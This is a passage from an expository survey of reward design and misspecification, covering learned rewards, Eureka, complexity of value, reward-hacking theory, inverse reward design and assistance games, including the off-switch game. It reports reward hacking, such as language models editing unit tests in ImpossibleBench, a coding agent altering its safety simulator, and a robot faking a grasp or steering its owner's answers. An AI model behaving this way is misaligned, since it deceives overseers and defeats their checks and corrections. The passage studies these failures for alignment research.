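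The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of reward parameters, so Sorg could tune all 324 entries of the foraging table at once. Over 5,000 steps, the method improved every agent that planned fewer than seven steps ahead. It made no difference to agents that planned seven steps ahead, which already foraged perfectly with the designer's own reward. Agents whose model of the grid left out the walls also learned to forage perfectly, but took more than ten times as long. Those that planned further ahead improved more slowly. These results slightly understate the computation the method needs, because Sorg ran the experiment with many settings of α and ξ to choose the best ones for each planning depth.

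Gradient methods typically reach a local optimum, a reward that no small change can improve. For example, if the navigation app has paid for the detour on trip A, moving a little money to B and C loses the detour on A without gaining either of the others, so a search by small steps never reaches the better reward, which pays for B and C together. Most bonuses also provide no gradient to follow, since a bonus of 0.59 on trip A changes the driver's behaviour no more than a bonus of zero.

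Randomness in the agent's choices smooths out these jumps. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that Yu and Ho obtained a continuous problem by assuming an agent with bounded rationality. But smoothing can change the answer. Suppose the driver takes a detour with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{bonus}-\text{loss})/0.1}}$$

A bonus that exactly covers the loss now works only half the time. Spending the whole budget on trip A earns the app about 0.30 on average, while splitting it equally between B and C earns about 0.22, which reverses the ranking of the two plans.

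Other methods learn a reward over many lifetimes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a reward function using the gradient of the agent's total score over a lifetime, computed through the agent's learning updates. The learned rewards captured when to explore and when to exploit what the agent had found. They also helped other kinds of learning agent, and agents in environments with altered dynamics. These were small proof-of-concept experiments, but they suggest that some of what makes a reward good carries over between agents, as it did between Sorg's two grids.

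With large neural networks, the gradient itself becomes hard to compute. Changing the reward changes the policy that training produces, and the exact formula for this effect uses a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. For a policy with a million parameters, the table has 10¹² entries. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) avoids the Hessian by giving the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably. The best policy then has an explicit form, with each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ sets the size of the bonus. The policy's response to a change in the reward can therefore be calculated from Q's response, which the agent can learn in much the same way as it learns Q.

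Their algorithm also saves time in the inner loop by only partly training the policy before each change to the reward. The number of samples it needs to bring the average squared gradient down to ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier method. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 samples instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, a gradient near zero means only that small changes to the reward barely affect the score, which is also true at a poor local optimum. The proof also assumes that the policy keeps improving at a steady rate until it is close to the best, which may not hold for real neural networks.

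Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, used a bilevel method to teach a robot with 29 joints to walk. One neural network supplied the reward and another controlled the robot, and training alternated between them in 4,096 parallel simulations. After 1,000 rounds of training, the robot with the learned reward was stepping forward steadily, while one trained on a hand-written reward was still struggling to balance. The final policy used about 12 per cent less energy by a measure based on joint torques. With this policy, the robot crossed the terrain without falling in every simulated trial and 90 per cent of physical trials. The researchers attribute the falls to hardware.

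The method still used the hand-written reward, a weighted sum of terms for speed, balance, smoothness and safety. The outer loop scored each policy by that reward and penalised the learned reward for disagreeing with it about which actions were better than average. After 1,000 steps of training, the robot scored 104 with a strong initial penalty and 47 with a weak one, but the best scores it eventually reached were almost the same. The experiment is good evidence that a learned reward can be easier to learn from than a hand-written one, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn to walk well without a hand-written definition of walking well.

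### Language models that write reward code

A gradient adjusts numbers in a reward whose form the designer has already chosen. A language model can also change the form, by writing the reward as a program. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of each task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward. The search then ran as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
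2. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. A fitness function supplied with the task scores each policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, with a record of how each of its terms and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The record helps because a single score doesn't show which part of the reward failed. In one task, where a robot hand turns an object, GPT-4 adjusted a coefficient, replaced the formula for the distance between fingers and object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

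Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds. This required training up to 400 policies per task, or 11,600 across all 29 tasks. It was practical only because the simulator ran on graphics processors and could train policies up to a thousand times faster. The final rewards beat those written by experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. Ma and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned for the experts' rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its rewards by the same fitness function used in the comparison.

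Four hundred candidates are a tiny sample of all possible programs. The method works because GPT-4's first candidates resemble rewards that people have written for similar tasks, so the search starts from a promising place. For the same reason, the candidates are unlikely to include an unusual reward, such as the negative reward for fish that worked best in Fish-or-Bait, unless the scores lead the model towards it.

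Better guesses reduce the number of candidates, but something still has to rank them, and the automated system in *RDA* likewise relies on a scoring function. The methods differ mainly in how they propose rewards and in what they use as the outer measure of success:

| Method | How it changes the reward | Outer measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Sorg | Gradient, within one life | Designer's reward at each step |
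| Zheng and colleagues | Gradient, over many lives | Total score over a lifetime |
| Saxena and colleagues | Gradient, with partly trained policies | People's preferences between trajectories, in the main application |
| Lu and colleagues | Gradient, alternating with policy training | Hand-written reward |
| Ma and colleagues | Programs written by a language model | Fitness function supplied with the task |

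Ma and colleagues also tested a version in which a person's written comments, instead of a fitness score, guided GPT-4. This removes the need for a formula, but the person has to judge the policies and can judge far fewer than 400. If nobody can recognise good behaviour when they see it, the outer loop has no objective to improve.

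## Why the objective itself is hard to write down

Every search for a reward needs an outer measure of success, and for many tasks nobody can write that measure down. A well-known argument holds that this becomes more serious as AI systems improve. It has three premises:

1. What people want depends on many features of the world.
2. No short description covers all of those features.
3. A strong optimiser pushes any feature missing from its reward to a bad value.

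If all three claims hold, a hand-written reward will fail once the task is broad enough and the agent is strong enough. Researchers have proved versions of the claim about optimisers, but only under conditions that some tasks don't meet.

### The complexity of value

Knox and colleagues list many features that matter in driving: progress towards the destination, journey time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. A passenger, a cyclist and a manufacturer would weigh these differently, and driving customs vary between regions. Measures such as miles per collision, which people sometimes calculate from reports to Californian regulators, cover only distance and one kind of bad event.

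A rule that depends on many features can still be short. The total of a million bank balances depends on a million numbers, but one line of code computes it. So the claim that human values have no short description needs its own argument. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this claim the complexity of value. In *Complexity of value*, he puts it in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. He claims that if programmers had to complete an AI's preferences in advance, "without further looking at humans", only preferences containing a large amount of data would lead to acceptable behaviour.

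That condition closely matches the looser sense of "closed form", a formula obtained without searching, training or collecting human data. A short program that learned what people want by studying them would not contradict the thesis. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, another version of the article, therefore denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution. It also distinguishes the thesis from the claim that AIs don't automatically do the right thing. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could exist even if good values could be written on one page, but then building a good AI might not be especially hard.

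Nobody has measured the complexity of value, and no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for given data. The thesis therefore rests largely on failed attempts to state human values briefly. For example, "Maximise pleasure" is brief, but LessWrong's *Complexity of value* raises the possibility that an AI might satisfy it by turning people into blobs in permanent ecstasy. Most people would reject that outcome, and a philosopher who accepted it would still have to define pleasure precisely enough for a machine.

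The reward for a narrow task can be easy to write down. A chess program can only choose moves, which affect almost nothing people care about besides the game, so counting wins is enough. An agent that can affect more needs a reward that covers more features. A household robot, for example, can also break a vase, wake a baby or let the cat out.

The harm from leaving a feature out of the objective depends on how the features combine. If ten features each contribute up to 10 points to a total, losing one removes at most 10 of the 100 possible points, but if their values are multiplied, losing one reduces the total to zero. The LessWrong article defends a view close to multiplication, called the fragility of value, on which an AI that ignored human values would probably create a world people considered worthless, even if it had no malice. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a related view,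 on which only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what is possible, and many futures that seem fantastically advanced fall far short. These are claims in moral philosophy, and someone who thinks that values add up has less reason to accept them. But even if values do add up, neglecting one feature can greatly reduce the total if that feature's value can fall far below zero.

### What an optimiser does to a missing feature

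*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several features and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being.

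A version with two features and simpler numbers shows the mechanism. Let A be revenue and W well-being, and suppose the designer wants A + W to be as large as possible. Each extra unit of revenue costs more well-being than the one before:

$$W = 10 - \frac{A^2}{10}$$

The system's reward is revenue alone, so it moves down this table:

| Revenue | Well-being | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
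| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The incomplete reward helps at first, because the first units of revenue reduce well-being only slightly. Beyond a revenue of 5, every further gain makes the designer worse off. The final result depends on how low well-being can go. If it can't fall below zero, the system stops at a revenue of 10 and the designer is back at the starting total. If it can fall to −80, the designer ends up with a total of −50.

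Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its reward is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to increase its reward. They also prove that optimising any incomplete reward will eventually push the designer's utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough and that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable.

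That last condition can fail. If each unit of revenue always reduced well-being by half a unit, the designer's total would be 10 + A/2, which would rise as long as revenue did. Also, every feature in the model competes for the same resources, whereas real features sometimes improve together, at least for a while. For example, gentle braking saves fuel and keeps passengers comfortable, so a reward for saving fuel could also improve comfort.

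In the same model, a robot that left every omitted feature unchanged could not cause this kind of harm, but protecting a long list of features that nobody has written down is difficult. Alternatively, the designer can revise the reward as the world changes. In the example, the designer would reward revenue until it reached 5 and then stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

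### When a proxy can be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) considers proxies of every kind, including those that contain all the right features but weight them wrongly. It defines a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy is unhackable, switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward.

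One of the paper's examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't choose rooms at random, because the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either room the proxy rewards.

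The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic half the time and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic 40 per cent of the time | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, if random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and a random policy can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction. Outside those two cases, some small shift will raise the value under one reward and lower it under the other. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But if the agent has a finite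 list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

They conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to people's broader values. But they acknowledge that the test is very strict, since a single disagreement between the reward and those values, even a harmless one, makes the reward hackable. For example, a reward for washing dishes undervalues policies that solve climate change, but an agent is unlikely to find such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

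A hackable proxy can also be nearly perfect. If it is never wrong by more than ε at any step, the policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the truly best policy by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.2. To use it, the designer needs a proxy that is accurate in every situation the agent could reach, including those nobody has imagined.

### How much a designer would have to specify

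*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats this difficulty as a question of information. In its setup, the designer must fix a proxy reward for outcomes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about that environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two extremes. A humanoid robot with random control software would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursued a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

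Avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward, measured in bits:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,D$$

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome, averaged over the possible environments. D measures the information needed to pick safe outcomes often enough, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

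A simple case shows why the two numbers multiply. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes fall into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be achievable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose whichever outcome the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the proxy needs a safe favourite in many different groups. For the agent's choice to be safe half the time, the designer must supply about 4 bits per group:

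$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 4$$

The total is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. It would be alarming only if safe outcomes were far rarer or the groups far more numerous. For a coding agent in a large company, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

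The theorem also assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's. Learning that one outcome is bad would then reveal nothing about an almost identical one, and nobody could learn values from examples. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, but rewards are still independent between clusters. If 1,000 clusters covered every outcome, at least one would be achievable with an average chance of 1 in 1,000 or better, so the multiplier 1/p could not exceed 1,000. The paper argues that clusters could be as hard to achieve as single outcomes, but this relies on further assumptions. The theorems therefore show how much a designer would have to specify if human values were complex and the agent could optimise perfectly, but they don't establish that human values are complex.

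Capability matters because a weak agent can't reach the worst outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get any of them accepted. The designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but could not list every trick in advance.

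### Thirty people and a four-number reward

The figures of 92 and 89 per cent that Ma and colleagues cite come from a survey of 24 practitioners, reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-two of them, or 92 per cent, had used trial and error on their most recent reward. The questionnaire asked whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, not whether they considered their rewards suboptimal. Twenty of the 24, or 83 per cent, had seen such behaviour. Respondents could tick several answers, and the figure of 89 per cent matches the share of ticked answers that reported a problem, 31 of 35. Seven people had seen an agent exploit a loophole in the reward. Eleven had responded to poor performance by changing the learning algorithm or its settings, so the reward may not always have been at fault.

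Booth and colleagues also ran a controlled study with 30 people who had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent on a version of the hunger-and-thirst task. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. Participants chose the four numbers in the reward table, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. Their reward had to work wherever the food and water were. After the first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, the researchers gave the rest a four-by-four one.

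A reward counted as valid if its best policy scored as well as the best policy for the score itself. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of participants submitted a valid reward. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The table ranks the states sensibly, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. This earns 0.3 per step, whereas a trip to the food will probably end with a walk back at −1 per step. Most participants (83 per cent) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

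These participants already had a precise objective. They could have used the score as the reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could have learned from that reward, but 97 per cent of participants added hints. The study therefore measures how well people turn a known objective into a reward. Designers who can't state their objective may make the same mistakes, and they have no score they can use to detect them.

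Trial and error also produced rewards suited to particular agents. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that performed much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed with them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07.

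### Rewards that prefer a crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. One of their tests compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten publications gave enough information for the test, and in seven of those nine, the reward function gave the car that crashed a higher reward.

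Simple arithmetic can make a reward function score a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a car 1 point for each stretch of progress and takes away 1 for a crash. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes earns 3, while a parked car earns 0.

Ranking the two trips correctly isn't enough, because the reward also determines how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If a fraction q of trips end in a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

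$$10(1-q) = 50q$$

which gives q = 1/6. This reward would favour driving even if one trip in seven ended in a crash. To limit crashes to one in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, none of the nine published rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver.

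A small penalty can be deliberate, since a large one may teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest defining the task with the full penalty and training with a smaller one that grows as the agent improves. Some of the publications also studied tasks quite unlike driving on real roads, including one presented as a racing game. Still, the designers could easily judge that a parked car is better than a crashed one. Their rewards failed because the weights were wrong, which can happen even with a short list of features.

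### Passing tests that no correct program can pass

DeepMind (2020) attributes the exploitation of loopholes to faults in the task specification, not in the learning algorithm. Recent language models also exploit loopholes. In *ImpossibleBench* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the unit tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by exploiting the tests, for example by editing them or writing code that recognised particular inputs. In a version built from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks.

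The rate on ordinary tasks is probably much lower, because a model can usually pass the tests by solving the problem. The experiment also tested finished models, so it doesn't establish that rewards for passing tests during training caused the behaviour. It does show that a capable model may pass the tests instead of following the instructions when the two conflict.

### Judging instead of defining

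People can often recognise a good result without being able to define one. For example, they can tell safe driving from dangerous driving without a formula for good driving. This does not refute the complexity of value, since Yudkowsky's thesis concerns preferences written without further evidence from people. But it weakens the practical conclusion, because a designer who can judge results may not need to write the objective down.

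People can judge only what they see. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that appeared to grasp an object by moving between it and the camera. People also can't judge every situation a strong agent might create, so something has to extend their judgements to new cases.

A language model might do this. Given the instruction "drive safely", it could fill in many of the details that a hand-written reward leaves out, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. Its billions of parameters may hold much of the data that Yudkowsky expects good preferences to require. This is a strong objection to the idea that designers must supply every detail. It also makes the 2026 theorem's assumption that outcomes are independent look less realistic, since a language model can generalize from one outcome to similar ones.

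But a model that understands an instruction may not act on it. The models in *ImpossibleBench* wrote programs that violated instructions they could read. Stricter wording greatly reduced this in some settings, and GPT-5 went from exploiting the tests in most tasks to doing so in about 1 per cent. If a language model instead scores another agent's work, its scores become the proxy. Training can then produce results that the model overrates, as it can with reward models learned from people's preferences.

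### Stopping before the proxy fails

A rough proxy may be good enough if the agent doesn't pursue it too far. In the example with revenue and well-being, a system that stopped at a revenue of 5 would give the designer the best possible total. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised to the right level, beats the best policy chosen with no information. The only condition is that the policies tied for best without information sometimes differ in their true value.

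*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The result counts as hacking only if the true reward is lower than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxies are not hackable under a version of this definition. In practice, developers often stop training early or penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

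Experience gives this approach some support. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that careful designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking. They also cited experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings, but not in the other four.

Goldilocks' law guarantees that a suitable level of optimisation exists but gives no way to find it. In some experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who could see only revenue would watch it climb from 5 to 30 with no sign of trouble. Limiting the agent also limits the good it can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* therefore proposes research on agents that keep updating their reward as they interact with the designer.

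## Treating the true reward as unknown

A designer who can't write the objective down can give the agent many candidate objectives instead of a single reward. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. The evidence may include a reward that somebody has written, as well as people's behaviour and choices. The designer no longer has to pick the right objective, but does have to supply the candidates, their starting probabilities (the prior), and a rule for how likely any piece of evidence would be if a given candidate were true (the evidence model).

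### Weighting objectives by their probability

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned this idea into a decision rule. Each of Dewey's candidates is a utility function U, which scores a complete history of what the agent did and observed. The agent chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_0, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here h₀ is the history so far, and h is a complete history that might follow if the agent takes action a. The inner sum scores h under every candidate and weights each score by that candidate's probability.

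Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers on the floor. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the owner considers them rubbish and a 0.2 probability that the owner wants to keep them. Asking the owner carries a 1-point penalty for annoyance.

| Action | Papers are rubbish (0.8) | Owner wants them (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
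| Ask, then act on the answer | 9 | −1 | 7 |

If the robot can only throw the papers out or leave them, it leaves them, whereas a robot that considered only the most probable candidate reward would throw them out.

Asking scores well because the formula uses P(U | h), the probabilities the robot will have after seeing the evidence in h. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point about a drone delivering a sandwich, which has to judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. If no more evidence could arrive, the robot would act exactly as if it had one fixed reward, the average of the candidates, which is −2 for throwing the papers out and 0 for leaving them.

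A wrong rule for P(U | h) can give the robot an incentive to manipulate the owner's answer. Suppose the robot could ask a leading question that always gets the answer "rubbish". If the rule treats that answer as conclusive, the leading question scores 10 − 1 = 9 and beats the honest question. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes such an agent as selecting the values it will come to possess. A correct rule removes this incentive by giving no weight to an answer the owner would have given either way. The probability then stays at 0.8, and the robot has annoyed the owner without learning anything.

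### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to rewards that designers write by hand. Singh and colleagues had asked which reward a designer should write for a limited agent. Inverse reward design instead assumes a limited designer, who found a reward that works well in the training environments and may not have thought about any others. The robot infers from the written reward what the designer probably wanted.

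Rewards in this model are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w a candidate for the true weights, and φ(w̃) the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment. The evidence model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tilde w)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tilde w'} e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tilde w')}$$

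A designer whose true reward is w is more likely to write the reward w̃ if the behaviour it produces scores well under w. The parameter β sets how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose the training map offers a dirt path and a grass path to the target. A designer who dislikes grass values the dirt path at 3 and the grass path at 1, and a designer who likes grass has the opposite values. Assume the designer could write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along each path, and chose the one for dirt. With β = 1, a designer who dislikes grass would write this reward with probability e³/(e³ + e), or 0.88, and one who likes grass would write it with probability 0.12. If the robot initially treated both kinds of designer as equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 0.88 to this designer disliking grass.

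The training map has no lava, so every candidate weight for lava predicts the written reward equally well, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. This holds even if the designer wrote a weight for lava, because the model depends only on how a reward makes the robot behave in training. Leaving out such weights helps protect against arbitrary numbers, but it also discards any weight the designer meant as a warning.

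The normalising term Z(w) takes a lot of computation. It sums over every reward the designer might have written, and for each one the robot must work out how it would have behaved under that reward. Ten features with ten possible weights each give 10¹⁰ planning problems. The robot can't drop the term, because a candidate reward that gave every trip a high value would then look probable whatever the designer wrote. The researchers approximate the term either by sampling possible rewards at random or by treating the written reward as if it were a set of expert demonstrations.

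### Driving around the lava

A robot can be uncertain about the weight for lava and still drive into it. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and crossing one lava square saves three steps that cost 1 each. Compared with the detour, the shortcut is worth −7, 3 or 13. The average is 3, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among candidate reward functions sampled from its beliefs. The shortcut's worst case is −7, so the robot takes the detour.

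"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava that had never appeared in training. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally was liable to drive into lava in both versions. A robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava, and in the second version it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

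A harder version had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer's reward was fitted to samples of dirt, grass and target, so its value for lava was arbitrary. Inverse reward design still kept the robot away from lava when the reward used the 50 numbers directly. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier often labelled at least one lava square as a target.

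A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, including, in the researchers' example, a giant pot of gold. Its choice can also change with the reference point used to define "worst", which in the calculation above was the detour. The researchers suggest that the robot should eventually use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

The designers in Lavaland were simulated, but *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested a related method with people. Participants wrote a separate reward for each training environment, and the program inferred one common reward by multiplying the likelihoods of the separate ones. In studies with grids and a robot arm, this took 51 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the shortfall from the best possible reward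 was 70 per cent smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid study, participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take, so the experiment tested how well they could express a known goal.

### A reward that only the human knows

In inverse reward design, the designer writes a reward function and has no further involvement. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a human and a robot who act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that only the human knows. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it learns that the human wants coffee in the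 morning, it makes coffee for the human but doesn't want any itself.

Both players gain when the robot learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach it. In the paper's example, the human and the robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. Making one of each is the human's best strategy whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A robot that assumes people ignore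 it will misread a human who is trying to teach it.

Finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP where the agent can't see the whole state. The hidden part here is θ, and the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the problem exponentially easier than a general game between two players with private information, but POMDPs are still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduces the complexity by a further exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant.

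### Why the robot gains from deferring

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, isolate one decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Write U for the action's value to the human, which the robot doesn't know. Acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring gains

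$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

over the better of the other two options. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be above or below zero. The human's decision is valuable because it depends on U. A switch that lightning might trip carries no such information, and the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

With the pile of papers, and ignoring the cost of asking, the numbers are:

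| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Throw them out | Let the owner decide | Owner's error rate above which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | −2 | 8 | 44 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.4 | 9.9 | 5 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The surer the robot is, the more reliable the owner has to be for the robot to let the owner switch it off. Sometimes a designer would want this. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the result protects the owner only to the extent that the robot's confidence is justified.

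### Larger assistance games

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about twenty or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their game, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

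A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what to do. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when somebody broke one misplaced block, it removed others like it.

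*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's hidden preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44 per cent. It asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. The users were simulated, and the assistant looks only one question ahead.

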